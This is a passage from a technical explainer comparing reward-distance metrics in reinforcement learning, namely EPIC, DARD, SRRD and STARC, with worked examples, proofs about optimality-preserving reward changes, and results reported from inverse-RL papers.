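| R(s,a,s') | The transition itself | γΦ(s') − Φ(s) |
| γR(s',A,S'') | Random steps from s' | γ²Φ(S'') − γΦ(s') |
| −R(s,A,S') | Random steps from s | Φ(s) − γΦ(S') |
| −γR(S',A,S'') | From successors of s to successors of s' | γΦ(S') − γ²Φ(S'') |

The last column adds up to zero on average, so DARD removes shaping completely. The second and third terms use only possible transitions. They remove the potentials of s and s' but introduce the potentials of S' and S''. The fourth term cancels these by using the reward for a transition from S' to S'', even though S'' is a successor of s' and not of S'.

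That step is often impossible. Away from the edges of the grid, the action that leads from s' to S'' also leads from S' to S'' only if S' and s' are the same cell, which happens a quarter of the time. The other three quarters of the transitions in the fourth term can't occur. But they span at most three cells, whereas EPIC uses jumps across the whole grid. Wulfe and colleagues acknowledge that these transitions are not quite realistic, but found that learned rewards were not very sensitive to the error.

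They tested DARD in two simulated environments. In Bouncing Balls, an agent moves to a goal while avoiding other balls, and in Reacher a robot arm reaches for a target. For each of several reward functions, they measured the distance to the true reward, trained an agent on the function and recorded the true reward the agent earned per episode. The table gives the results for transitions collected with random actions, averaged over five runs:

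| Reward function | Balls: DARD | Balls: EPIC | Balls: earned | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Shaped | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Shaped, with noise on infeasible transitions | 0 | 0.642 | 12.2 | 0 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Learned from labels on shuffled transitions | 0.012 | 0.014 | 11.9 | 0.031 | 0.027 | 80.4 |
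| Learned from preferences | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

The third row is similar to the grid example. In Bouncing Balls, EPIC gives 0.642, the same as a plain correlation with no canonical form. The noise averages out to about zero, so EPIC's averages contain nothing to cancel the shaping. The fifth row supports the explanation that EPIC fails because it evaluates the network on transitions outside its training data. Adding randomly combined states and successors, the kind of transition EPIC uses, to the training data reduced the EPIC distance in Bouncing Balls from 0.690 to 0.014.

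In Reacher, EPIC puts the reward learned from preferences closer to the true reward than the one learned from labels, although agents trained on the preference reward earn less than half as much. DARD ranks the two correctly, but its distances of 0.050 and 0.064 barely reflect how much worse those agents perform. The Bouncing Balls result needs a caveat because the researchers gave the networks features they expected to go wrong on unrealistic transitions, such as the squared distance between a ball's positions before and after a step. The Reacher networks received no such features, and EPIC's errors there were smaller.

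DARD does badly when transitions near a given state all have almost the same reward. Its canonical form subtracts nearby rewards from each other, which leaves little except the learned reward's errors. Wulfe and colleagues found this in Point Maze, where Gleave and colleagues had tested EPIC. For a reward learned from labels, DARD gave a distance of 0.195 with random actions, against 0.015 for EPIC. When they made each time step five times as long, so that neighboring transitions differed more, DARD's distance fell to 0.016. The true reward here doesn't depend on the next state, and the learned rewards mostly didn't either, so EPIC's unrealistic transitions did little to distort its distances.

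### The three-state cycle

DARD's fourth term suggests that two rewards could be far apart even if they agree on every possible transition. Skalse and colleagues confirm this in *STARC* with an example of three states in a cycle. Both available actions take s₁ to s₂, s₂ to s₃ and s₃ to s₁. Both rewards are zero on these transitions, so every policy earns zero under both. On impossible transitions, R₁ is 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, and R₂ is the reverse.

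For a possible transition, all four terms of the canonical form are zero. For an impossible one, the second and third terms are zero, but the fourth uses an impossible transition, whose reward averages 0.5 over the two actions. With γ = 0.9, it subtracts 0.45. This gives the following canonical values:

| Transitions | Number | Canonical R₁ | Canonical R₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 6 | 0 | 0 |
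| Impossible, first action | 6 | 0.55 | −0.45 |
| Impossible, second action | 6 | −0.45 | 0.55 |

If the correlation weights all 18 transitions equally, it is −0.993, and the DARD distance is √(1.993/2) ≈ 0.998. These are the values for almost perfectly opposite rewards, even though the two rewards are identical in practice.

This calculation draws s and s' independently, as *STARC* does when it restates the definition of DARD. Wulfe and colleagues instead define the distance with a joint distribution over whole transitions, and they took the transitions from trajectories in their experiments. If only transitions that can occur are used, both canonical rewards in the cycle are zero everywhere and the correlation is undefined. The distance is then also undefined, or 0 under the convention that two zero rewards are identical.

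The underlying problem remains when the dynamics are random. Suppose there are again three states, but every action leads to one of the other two with equal probability, so only staying put is impossible. The first reward is 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, on every transition. The second reward is the same, except that it gives 10 more for staying in s₃, which no policy can collect because that transition never occurs.

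The successors of s₁ are s₂ and s₃, and those of s₂ are s₁ and s₃. For the real transition from s₁ to s₂, the fourth term therefore includes the transition from s₃ to s₃ with probability 1/4, which subtracts 0.9·10/4 = 2.25 from the second canonical reward. The same happens for the transition from s₂ to s₁, but not for the other four pairs of states. The first canonical reward is 0.5 or −0.5, depending on the action. Over the 12 real transitions, the variance is 0.25 for the first canonical reward and 1.375 for the second, and their covariance is 0.25. The correlation is 0.43 and the DARD distance is about 0.54.

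Wulfe and colleagues assert in an appendix that, with a correct model of the dynamics, DARD treats two rewards as equivalent if they agree on all transitions that can occur. The example shows that this isn't true in general, because of the fourth term.

Using only real transitions is also risky, because a transition missing from the data may be rare rather than impossible. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. If neither the data nor the dynamics model contains a collision, two rewards that differ only on collisions can have a DARD distance of zero.

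### The Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance

A data set usually lacks many possible transitions and all impossible ones. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) studied the case where the reward is known only for the transitions in the data, in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*. EPIC's usual estimate adds up the available rewards but divides by the number there would be in complete data, so missing transitions distort the averages.

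One experiment demonstrated the effect with eight states, one action and a constant reward of 1, plus random shaping with potentials between -20 and 20. With complete data, EPIC gave one transition the same canonical reward in each of 1,000 trials. The standard deviation of that canonical reward rose to 2.84 with about a third of the transitions missing, and to 7.36 with 77% missing. Since the unshaped reward never changed, all of this variation came from shaping that EPIC failed to remove.

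Their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) uses a longer canonical form:

C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S₁) − R(s,A,S₂) − γR(S₃,A,S₄) + γ²R(S₁,A,S₅) − γR(S₂,A,S₆) + γR(S₃,A,S₆) − γ²R(S₄,A,S₅)].

S₁ and S₂ are successors of s' and s, as in DARD. S₃ is any state from which a transition in the data starts, and S₄ is a successor of S₃. The first four terms remove the potentials of s and s' but leave those of S₁ to S₄. Each of the other four terms starts from one of these four states, which cancels that state's potential, and ends in S₅ or S₆, which are successors of S₁ or S₂. The potentials of S₅ and S₆ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel too.

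Six of the eight terms use only transitions that follow the dynamics. The last two, from S₃ to S₆ and from S₄ to S₅, can also include transitions that don't. Some of their transitions are real, because S₂ is among the possible values of S₃ and S₁ is among those of S₄, so the data usually contain some rewards to average. The extra terms take more computation. With 100 transitions to compare and 100 sampled state-action pairs, SRRD and DARD need on the order of a million reward evaluations, while EPIC needs about ten thousand.

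Nyanhongo and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for SRRD. They bound the shaping that remains, relative to the size of the canonical reward, by M/Z for EPIC, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/(3Z) for SRRD, where M is the largest potential and Z is the largest unshaped reward. But their proof bounds the remaining shaping by 2M for all three methods. The relative bounds differ only because the proof divides 2M by the largest possible canonical reward. That reward grows with the number of terms left when data are missing, which is two for EPIC, three for DARD and six for SRRD. A longer formula therefore gets a better bound even if it removes no more shaping. Nyanhongo and colleagues caution that the ranking may not hold in practice.

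The experiments are better evidence. On a 20×20 grid and in a version of Bouncing Balls, the researchers compared samples of a reward with samples of a shaped version of it, so the correct distance was always zero. They varied the amount of data from 1 to 2,000 trajectories and averaged the results over 200 trials. SRRD needed less data than DARD to approach zero, and DARD generally needed less than EPIC. When the agent could move only to adjacent cells, the data covered less than 10% of all triples no matter how many trajectories they collected, and EPIC did hardly better than a plain correlation. Part of the error comes from how the estimates handle missing data. Dividing by the number of transitions present in the data generally made the estimates more accurate when data were scarce, though SRRD was still the most accurate.

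Another experiment tested whether the distances could identify which agent a reward belonged to. The researchers inferred rewards from agents' trajectories, or wrote them by hand, and assigned each new reward to the agent whose known rewards were closest. They tested four kinds of reward in each of seven domains, including grids, the video game StarCraft II and hospital records. SRRD was the most accurate in 23 of the 28 cases. For hand-written rewards on a grid, it matched 75.8% to the correct agent, compared with 70.0% for DARD, 69.3% for EPIC and 69.8% for a plain correlation. This is a weaker test than ranking policies, since two agents' rewards can be easy to tell apart for reasons unrelated to behavior.

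SRRD can leave much of the shaping in place. In a smaller experiment on a 15×15 grid, Nyanhongo and colleagues compared two shaped versions of the same reward, using every feasible transition. The two are equivalent, so the distance should be 0, but SRRD gave about 0.58. EPIC and DARD gave between 0.63 and 0.70, close to the 0.71 of unrelated rewards. Leaving out impossible transitions keeps their arbitrary rewards from affecting the distance, but all three canonical forms need some of those transitions to cancel shaping. The researchers also tried estimating the missing rewards by regression. This helped when the reward was a simple function of the state and action, but usually made the results worse when it wasn't. This is the same extrapolation problem that DARD was meant to avoid.

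Even with complete data, SRRD and DARD do not remove redistribution of reward among successors that can occur. For example, the two rewards in *STARC*'s two-state environment differ only by redistribution. A random action there leads to the same mix of successors from both states, so the extra terms in the SRRD and DARD formulas are constant across transitions and don't affect the correlation. This leaves R(s,a,s') plus γ times the average reward on leaving s', minus the average reward on leaving s. With equal weight on the six possible transitions, the correlation is −0.02 and both distances are about 0.72, compared with 0.70 for EPIC.

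There is a way to remove shaping without using any impossible transitions. Nyanhongo and colleagues note that one can keep adding terms to the canonical form, each a step further into the future, and that every step shrinks the remaining shaping by a factor of γ. With γ = 0.9, less than 1% is left after 44 steps. If all the added steps follow the dynamics, the sum approaches

R(s,a,s') + γV(s') − V(s),

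apart from a constant, where V(s) is the value of s for an agent that acts at random. V depends only on transitions that can occur, so shaping cancels exactly and impossible transitions play no part. Skalse and colleagues include this form among those they test in *STARC*. Nyanhongo and colleagues object to its cost, because in a large environment someone has to train a network to estimate V, and the purpose of comparing rewards directly was to avoid expensive training. And since R(s,a,s') is still in the formula, redistribution among the possible successors is too.

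## Changes that keep the best policies but reorder the others

Shaping, scaling and redistribution don't change the order of policies. A wider group of changes keeps the best policies best but can reorder the rest. For example, when the commuter's reward for walking from Home rose from 6 to 9.5, walking moved from last place to second. EPIC counts the two reward functions as different, although an agent that always finds the best plan would behave identically under both.

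### The condition for keeping the same optimal actions

Skalse and colleagues define these changes in their *Invariance* paper with the same inequality that describes what an optimal agent's trips reveal. Given the dynamics τ and the discount factor γ, R₂ is an optimality-preserving change of R₁ if some function Ψ, which assigns a number to each state, satisfies

E[R₂(s,a,S') + γΨ(S')] ≤ Ψ(s) for every s and a,

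with equality exactly for the actions that are optimal in s under R₁. Someone who watches trips knows the optimal actions only in the states the agent visits, but here the condition covers every state.

For the commuter with the higher reward for walking, Ψ is 9.8 at Home, 10 at Stuck and 0 at the Office. At Home, the left side is 0.8·10 + 0.2·0.9·10 = 9.8 for riding and 9.5 for walking. At Stuck, it is 10 for riding and 6 for walking. In both states it equals Ψ only for riding, which was the only optimal action under the original reward, so the condition holds.

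Let g(s,a) be the gap between the two sides of the inequality. Then

E[R₂(s,a,S')] = Ψ(s) − γE[Ψ(S')] − g(s,a),

where g is zero for the optimal actions and positive for all others. This equation is a recipe for every optimality-preserving change. Choose any Ψ, choose any positive gap for each action that isn't optimal, and split the resulting averages among the successors in any way. The terms with Ψ are shaping with the potential −Ψ, averaged over successors, and the splitting is redistribution. Only the freedom to choose the gaps is new.

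The gaps are the advantages with the sign reversed, so the three meanings of "same behavior" differ in how much they determine about the gaps. A softmax policy with a known β determines every gap, the policy order determines the gaps up to one common factor, and the optimal policies determine only which gaps are zero. Under the commuter's original reward, the gap is 3.8 for walking from Home and 4 for getting off when stuck. Doubling both gaps preserves the order of all policies, while reducing the first to 0.3 preserves the best plan but not the full order.

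A policy's return is the best possible return minus the gaps of the actions it takes, discounted and weighted by how often it takes them. Getting off when stuck happens on 20% of bus trips, one step after the start, so it lowers the return by 0.2·0.9·4 = 0.72, from 9.8 to 9.08.

### Why the condition is exact

Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards have the same optimal actions in every state if and only if one is an optimality-preserving change of the other. The key step in the proof is to show that Ψ is the optimal value function of R₂, which gives the best expected return available from each state.

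Suppose first that some Ψ satisfies the condition. Every state has at least one optimal action under R₁, so at least one action in each state turns the inequality into an equality. Therefore

Ψ(s) = max over a of E[R₂(s,a,S') + γΨ(S')].

This is the Bellman optimality equation for R₂, and the optimal value function of R₂ satisfies it too. The equation has only one solution because taking a maximum cannot increase the largest difference between two solutions, and multiplying by γ shrinks it. The same argument works for the Bellman equation of a fixed policy, with an average in place of the maximum.

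So Ψ is the optimal value function of R₂, and the left side of the condition is the optimal Q-value of action a under R₂. An action is optimal under R₂ exactly when this Q-value equals Ψ(s). The condition requires this equality to hold for exactly the actions that are optimal under R₁, so the two rewards have the same optimal actions.

For the other direction, suppose R₁ and R₂ have the same optimal actions, and let Ψ be the optimal value function of R₂. The inequality holds because no Q-value exceeds the optimal value. Equality holds exactly for the optimal actions of R₂, which are also the optimal actions of R₁.

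The result also holds for policies. An optimal policy that takes every optimal action with positive probability shows which actions are optimal, so it determines the reward up to optimality-preserving changes. The set of all optimal policies does the same. Here "optimal" means optimal from every state, because a policy that is optimal only from Home could take any action at the Airport.

### How the dynamics decide which changes are harmless

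Potential shaping preserves the optimal policies under any dynamics, but the change to the commuter's reward for walking preserves them only if traffic is light enough.

Let q be the probability that the bus gets stuck. Riding and staying on the bus is worth (1 − q)·10 + q·0.9·10 = 10 − q. Under the original reward, walking is worth 6, so riding is best for every q. After the change, walking is worth 9.5, so riding is still best when q is 0.2, the two plans tie at 0.5, and walking is best at 0.6.

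The best policy also depends on the discount factor. With q back at 0.2, riding is worth 8 + 2γ, which is 9.8 for γ = 0.9 and 9.4 for γ = 0.7. A less patient commuter, with γ = 0.7, would therefore walk under the changed reward but ride under the original one.

### Three actions in one state

The gaps between actions' rewards can produce a large EPIC distance on their own. In an environment with one state and three actions, the rewards (1, 0.9, 0) and (1, 0, 0.9) both make the first action best but reverse the order of the other two. There is only one possible successor state, so neither redistribution nor impossible transitions contribute to the distance.

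With one state, the terms γm(s') and γm̄ in EPIC's canonical form cancel, which leaves each reward minus the average over actions. The average is 1.9/3 ≈ 0.633 for both rewards:

| Action | First reward | Second reward | Canonical first | Canonical second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 0.367 | 0.367 |
| Second | 0.9 | 0 | 0.267 | −0.633 |
| Third | 0 | 0.9 | −0.633 | 0.267 |

The products of the two canonical columns sum to −0.203, and the squares of each column sum to 0.607. The correlation is therefore −0.335, which gives an EPIC distance of √(1.335/2) ≈ 0.82, larger than the 0.71 between two uncorrelated rewards.

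For an agent that always finds the best action, this distance greatly overstates the disagreement. The agent takes the first action under either reward, so it performs just as well when trained on the wrong one.

The large EPIC distance does reflect a real loss for agents that may settle for the second-best action. Suppose the first reward is the true one. An agent that always takes the second-best action earns 0.9 per step if it learned from the true reward, but 0 if it learned from the other one. A softmax agent with β = 5 takes the best action under the reward it learned from 62% of the time, the second-best 38% and the worst 0.4%. It earns an average of 0.96 per step if it learned from the true reward, but only 0.62 if it learned from the other one.

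The distance can be even larger with more actions. Suppose one reward function gives 1 to the first of 101 actions, 0.99 to fifty of the others and 0 to the remaining fifty, and a second swaps the values of the two groups of fifty. The EPIC distance between them is 0.995, though they have the same best action.

Conversely, the rewards (1, 0.99, 0) and (0.99, 1, 0) have different best actions, but their EPIC distance is only about 0.009. If either is the true reward, an agent that optimizes the other loses 0.01 per step.

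Subtracting the average from a three-action reward gives a vector in a plane, and dividing that vector by its length gives a point on a circle. The EPIC distance between two rewards whose points are an angle θ apart is sin(θ/2). The circle has three arcs of 120°, one for each best action, and the arcs meet where two actions tie for best. The rewards (1, 0.9, 0) and (1, 0, 0.9) lie near opposite ends of one arc, about 110° apart, while (1, 0.99, 0) and (0.99, 1, 0) lie on either side of a boundary between arcs, about 1° apart.

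### Why the usual canonical forms cannot remove this freedom

Shaping terms form a linear subspace, and each class of equivalent rewards is a shifted copy of this subspace. A canonical form removes shaping because it is a linear map that sends every shaping term to zero, so it gives the same result for every reward in a class. *STARC*, by Skalse and colleagues, includes linearity in its definition of a canonical form.

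The rewards with a given set of optimal actions form a cone instead. Multiplying a reward in this class by a positive number gives another member, and so does adding two members, because the sum satisfies the same inequalities with Ψ₁ + Ψ₂ as the value function. Subtracting two members can give a reward outside the class. For example, (1, 0.9, 0) and (1, 0, 0.9) both make the first action best, but their difference, (0, 0.9, −0.9), makes the second action best. Adding this difference to (1, 0.9, 0) gives (1, 1.8, −0.9), for which the first action is no longer best.

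A linear canonical form that takes the same value throughout this class would have to map the difference between any two rewards in the class to zero. These differences include (1, 0, 0), which is (2, 0, 0) minus (1, 0, 0), and multiples of (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which come from varying the rewards of the other two actions. Every three-action reward is a linear combination of these vectors, so the canonical form would map every reward to zero.

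One nonlinear canonical form gives every optimal action a reward of 1 and every other action a reward of 0. Computing it requires finding the optimal policies, which a direct comparison of rewards is supposed to avoid. It is also discontinuous, since the nearly equal rewards (1, 0.99, 0) and (0.99, 1, 0) become (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0).

A short derivation shows that any distance that ignores these changes must be discontinuous, meaning that a tiny change to a reward can move it by more than a tiny distance. The derivation requires continuity only at rewards that rank some policies above others, because every useful distance that ignores scale is discontinuous at the zero reward. This is because a reward can shrink towards zero without its distance from any other reward changing. EPIC is continuous at every reward that ranks some policies above others.

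Suppose a continuous distance is zero between any two rewards with the same optimal actions. In the three-action environment:

1. For any ε between 0 and 1, the rewards (1, 1 − ε, 0) and (1, 0, 0) have the same best action, so the distance between them is 0. As ε shrinks, the former approaches (1, 1, 0). By continuity, the distance from (1, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 0) is also 0.
2. The same argument with (1 − ε, 1, 0) puts (0, 1, 0) at distance 0 from (1, 1, 0).
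3. By the triangle inequality, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are at distance 0 from each other, although they have different best actions.

Repeating this for the other pairs of actions shows that the distance between any two rewards is 0, excluding rewards that rank all policies equally. On the circle, the distance is zero along each arc and, because it is continuous, also zero across the points where the arcs meet.

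The argument extends to larger environments. Consider a reward that gives 0 to one chosen action in each state and −1 to every other action. The chosen actions are the only optimal ones, and Ψ = 0 everywhere. If a second choice of actions differs in one state, raising the reward of its action there from −1 towards 0 leaves the optimal policy unchanged until the two actions tie. Starting from the second choice's reward and raising the first choice's action in that state leads to the same tied reward, so both original rewards are at distance 0 from it and from each other. Changing one state at a time connects any two deterministic policies, and rewards with more ties are limits of rewards without ties.

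The only exception is an environment with a single choice between two actions, because a tie between them makes all policies equal. With one state and two actions, the EPIC distance is 0 if the two rewards have the same best action and 1 if they don't.

The jump reflects how a perfect optimizer behaves. If the true reward is (1, 0, 0), an agent that learns (1, 0.99, 0) loses no true reward, while one that learns (0.99, 1, 0) loses all of it. No continuous distance can track this loss. A discontinuous distance could, but it would be hard to estimate near a tie, because a small error in the learned reward could change the result completely. *STARC* avoids this problem by using the policy order as its standard.

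### Ties and the zero reward

Rewards with ties caused difficulty long before anyone proposed these distances. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterized all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. A policy can be optimal even when actions it never takes are equally good, so their gaps may be zero. If the reward is zero everywhere, all gaps are zero and every policy is optimal, so this reward fits any behavior. The same is true of any constant reward in an endless process.

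Ng and Russell dealt with this ambiguity by looking for the reward that best separates the observed policy from the others. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the reward in their setting depended only on the state.

Skalse and colleagues exclude such rewards by assuming that the demonstrator takes every optimal action with positive probability. An action the demonstrator never takes must then be suboptimal, so its gap is positive. Without this assumption, the rewards no longer fall into separate classes. For example, the zero reward would fit both a demonstrator who always takes the first action and one who always takes the second, while (1, 0, 0) would fit only the first demonstrator.

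The assumption is demanding, since a person with two equally good routes may always take the same one. An observer would then wrongly conclude that the other route is worse. Skalse and colleagues consider this error mild if the purpose is to find a good policy, because the learned reward doesn't make any bad action optimal and only stops the agent from choosing the other route. The error would be more serious if a constraint closed the usual route, because the learned reward could rank the equally good route below a bad one.

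### Choosing one reward from the feasible set

The feasible reward set is the set of all rewards that make a demonstrator's policy optimal. The definition usually lets other policies tie with the demonstrator's, so the set includes the zero reward unless another condition excludes it. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) describe the set using the polytope of discounted visit counts, where each policy is a point and each reward defines a direction. The feasible set contains the directions in which no point lies further out than the demonstrator's. Together, these directions form the normal cone at the demonstrator's point. Kim and colleagues also describe the set with an inequality, which is the condition on Ψ in different notation.

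A reward is either in the feasible set or outside it. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, proposed measuring instead how far the demonstrator's return falls short of the best possible return under a candidate reward. If the commuter's reward for walking were 9.9, the bus plan would fall short by 0.1. The feasible set excludes this reward, but the new measure treats it as almost compatible. They also proved that no algorithm can estimate the feasible set efficiently when the number of states is very large, even if rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features. Their measure makes efficient algorithms possible in that case.

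However, the shortfall depends on the reward's scale. Dividing every reward by 100 divides the shortfall by 100, and a reward that is zero everywhere has a shortfall of zero. Lazzati and colleagues limit rewards to values between −1 and 1, which stops inflated rewards from producing large shortfalls, but tiny rewards can still produce small ones.

An algorithm that plans with a reward must choose one from the set. Following Ng and Russell's idea, Kim and colleagues choose the feasible reward that maximizes the difference between the demonstrators' average return and the return of a baseline policy known to be worse. To fix the scale, they require rewards to be nonnegative and add up to 1. This rules out the zero reward. It still allows a constant reward, but the baseline comparison excludes that reward because it gives all policies the same return.

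When demonstrators are imperfect by at most a stated amount, each one's feasible set of rewards is larger, and the method keeps only the rewards that fit every demonstrator. One test used a 20×20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew about only one portal. The test measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best possible return under the learned reward. This shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty, while a maximum entropy method stayed near 0.55. A constant reward would score 0, the best possible score, so the result doesn't show that the learned reward separates good policies from bad ones.

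The second test does check this. It used a small language model trained to score answers to arithmetic problems that require calls to five tools. The training data came from demonstrators who each knew one tool. With all five demonstrators, the model scored the optimal answer higher than a nearly optimal one 75% of the time. A constant reward would achieve 50%, and the maximum entropy method averaged 32%.

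### Average and worst-case choices

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, choose the average of the feasible rewards instead. Because a policy's expected return is linear in the reward, the policy that is optimal for the average reward also has the smallest average shortfall across those rewards, so one round of planning is enough to find it.

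The result depends on how the average weights the rewards. Lazzati and Metelli prove that even weighting all rewards between −1 and 1 equally can favor some policies over others. In a small example with two states, the agent can stay in the first state or move to the second, where it remains forever and chooses between two actions. The four rewards are drawn independently and uniformly from −1 to 1, with γ = 0.9. Staying forever is worth 10 times its reward. Moving is worth its own reward plus 9 times the larger of the two rewards in the second state. That larger reward averages 1/3, so staying is optimal with probability (1 − 0.9/3)/2 = 0.35. Each of the two policies that stay is optimal for 17.5% of rewards, and each of the two that move is optimal for 32.5%.

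Lazzati and Metelli remove this bias by limiting the values and advantages instead of the rewards, with limits that give every deterministic policy an equal share. For an optimal demonstrator with a deterministic policy, the rescaled average reward is then 1 for the demonstrated action and 0 for the others in each visited state. In a state the demonstrator never visits, every action gets 1/k, where k is the number of actions.

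This form follows from the recipe with Ψ and the gaps. The limits on Ψ are symmetric around zero, so Ψ averages 0. Each gap is uniform between 0 and the same upper limit C, so it averages C/2. The average reward is then 0 for the demonstrated action and −C/2 for the others, which rescales to 1 and 0. The constant this adds is harmless in the endless process that Lazzati and Metelli study. In a task that ends, 0 and −1 would be safer, because a reward of 1 for every demonstrated action could favor taking longer to finish.

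A policy that is optimal for the average reward is provably also optimal for the demonstrator's true reward in the same environment. The weighting determines how the average reward ranks the other policies. For the commuter, using 0 and −1, staying on the bus is worth 0, getting off when stuck −0.18 and walking −1, which matches their order under the original reward. Raising the original reward for walking to 9.5 reverses the true order of the last two plans, but the average reward stays the same because the best plan has not changed.

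For (1, 0.9, 0) and (1, 0, 0.9), the average reward is (1, 0, 0), which ranks the second and third actions equally. It lies in the middle of the arc, at an EPIC distance of 0.46 from each of the two original rewards.

In an earlier paper, *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) choose whatever minimizes the largest possible loss over the feasible set. If the goal is to output a reward, this choice is the Chebyshev center, the point whose greatest distance from any member of the set is as small as possible. They point out that this center can lie outside the feasible set. For an optimal demonstrator and the ordinary L2 distance, it stays inside because the set is convex.

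The center depends on the distance used to measure the loss. With the EPIC distance and three actions, the center of the 120° arc is again (1, 0, 0). The furthest feasible rewards are 60° away, at an EPIC distance of sin 30° = 0.5, so even unlimited demonstrations of the best action cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 from the true reward.

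## Removing redistribution by averaging over the dynamics

Skalse and colleagues wanted a distance that is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way. The canonical form then has to remove redistribution as well as shaping, so it has to use the dynamics. Their main example is

c(R)(s,a,s') = E[R(s,a,S') − V(s) + γV(S')],

where S' follows the dynamics after action a in state s, and V is the value function of some fixed policy π, computed with R itself. They call this form Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL). The right side doesn't contain s', so all successors of a state and action get the same number.

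The average of R(s,a,S') + γV(S') is the Q-value of taking a and then following π. The canonical reward is therefore Q(s,a) − V(s), the advantage of taking a in s over following the fixed policy π.

Suppose the fixed policy makes the commuter ride or walk with equal probability. Under the original reward, V is (10 + 6)/2 = 8 at Stuck. Riding from Home has a Q-value of 0.8·10 + 0.2·0.9·8 = 9.44 and walking has 6, so V is 7.72 at Home. The table compares this reward with the two harmless variants from earlier, one shaped with potentials 2, 5 and 0, and one that pays 7.5 for a smooth ride and 10 for getting stuck:

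| State and action | Average reward: original | Shaped | Redistributed | Canonical form of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home, ride | 8 | 6.9 | 8 | 1.72 |
| Home, walk | 6 | 4 | 6 | −1.72 |
| Stuck, ride | 10 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| Stuck, walk | 6 | 1 | 6 | −2 |

Under the canonical reward, the three plans are worth 2.08, 1.36 and −1.72, each exactly 7.72 less than under the original.

### Why both freedoms disappear

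Redistribution doesn't change any Q-function, so it doesn't change V or the difference Q(s,a) − V(s) either. Shaping with a potential Φ lowers both Q(s,a) and V(s) by Φ(s), so their difference stays the same. Two rewards that differ by any combination of redistribution and shaping therefore have the same canonical form.

Conversely, if R₁ and R₂ have the same canonical form, they differ only by shaping and redistribution, because c(R) is a shaped and redistributed version of R. Shaping R with the potential V gives R(s,a,s') + γV(s') − V(s), and replacing this with its average over successor states is a redistribution. These two steps turn R₁ into the shared canonical form, and reversing the same steps for R₂ turns that form into R₂.

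A STARC metric removes scale by dividing each canonical reward by its length, unless the reward is zero everywhere. It then measures the distance between the results. The length and the distance can use any of the usual norms. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses half the L2 distance, which gives values from 0 to 1, the same range as EPIC.

If this distance is zero and neither canonical reward is zero, then c(R₂) = k·c(R₁) for some positive k. Because c is linear, k·c(R₁) = c(kR₁), so R₂ and kR₁ differ only by shaping and redistribution and rank all policies identically. Conversely, by Skalse and Abate's theorem, two rewards with the same policy order differ only by changes that the distance ignores. The distance is therefore zero if and only if the policy orders agree.

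This rule also holds for rewards that rank all policies equally. Their canonical form is zero everywhere, so they are at distance 0 from each other and 0.5 from every other reward. EPIC's correlation can be undefined for these rewards.

Averaging over the dynamics correctly gives a distance of 0 for the pairs that misled EPIC and DARD. In *STARC*'s two-state environment, EPIC gave R₁ and R₂ a distance of 0.70, and the state-action rewards r and r' a distance of 0.62. With a random policy, all four rewards have the same canonical form, with values of 0.337 and −0.337 for the two actions in s₁, and 0.062 and −0.062 for those in s₂. Impossible transitions have no weight in the average, so the distance between the two rewards in the three-state cycle is also 0, whereas DARD could give 0.998.

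### What the method needs

Any policy can serve as π, but Skalse and colleagues stress that it must be the same for every reward. If the commuter's original reward is canonicalized once with the random policy and once with the policy of always riding, its distance from itself is 0.38 instead of 0. When all rewards share a policy, the choice of policy doesn't affect which distances are zero, and it changes the others by at most a constant factor in a given environment. This follows from regret bounds that all STARC metrics satisfy.

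Unreachable states have to be removed before the calculation. If the unreachable Airport is left in, cutting its reward for riding from 10 to 0 changes its canonical rewards from 2 and −2 to −3 and 3. The STARC distance between the original and changed reward functions is then 0.68 instead of 0. Drawing the states from trajectories avoids this problem but gives rarely visited states little weight.

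In a small environment, V can be found by solving a system of linear equations, one per state, and the averages can be computed from the transition probabilities. For large environments, Skalse and colleagues propose training a neural network to estimate V for a fixed π, then estimating the averages, lengths and distances from samples. This requires only the ability to sample successor states, not knowledge of the transition probabilities.

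Averaging over successors requires more than one successor per state and action. Trajectories recorded in a continuous environment rarely contain the same state twice, and with a single successor the estimate is R(s,a,s') + γV(s') − V(s), which still contains the redistribution. A simulator that can restart from a chosen state solves this by sampling several successors. For the L2 distance, two independent successors per state and action are enough in principle, because the product of a value from one and a value from the other is an unbiased estimate of the product of the averages.

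Another way to canonicalize is to choose the reward with the smallest L2 norm among all those that differ from R only by shaping and redistribution. This reward is unique and is the projection of R onto the directions in which the polytope of visit counts extends. It is convenient for proofs, but Skalse and colleagues left it out of their experiments because it required too much computation.

### The Reacher test

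Skalse and colleagues tried the sampling method in Reacher, the simulated robot arm that Wulfe and colleagues had used. A state consists of 11 numbers and an action of two. The original reward penalizes the distance from the fingertip to the target and large actions. The researchers compared it with four others, using a random policy, γ = 0.99 and a four-layer network for V. They used the full L2 distance, which runs from 0 to 2:

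| Reward compared with the original | Estimated distance | True distance |
|---|---|---|
| Original plus random shaping | 0.8968 | 0 |
| Original plus a weaker second target | 1.2570 | Unknown, expected to be small |
| Random linear function of the transition | 1.3778 | About 1.41 if unrelated |
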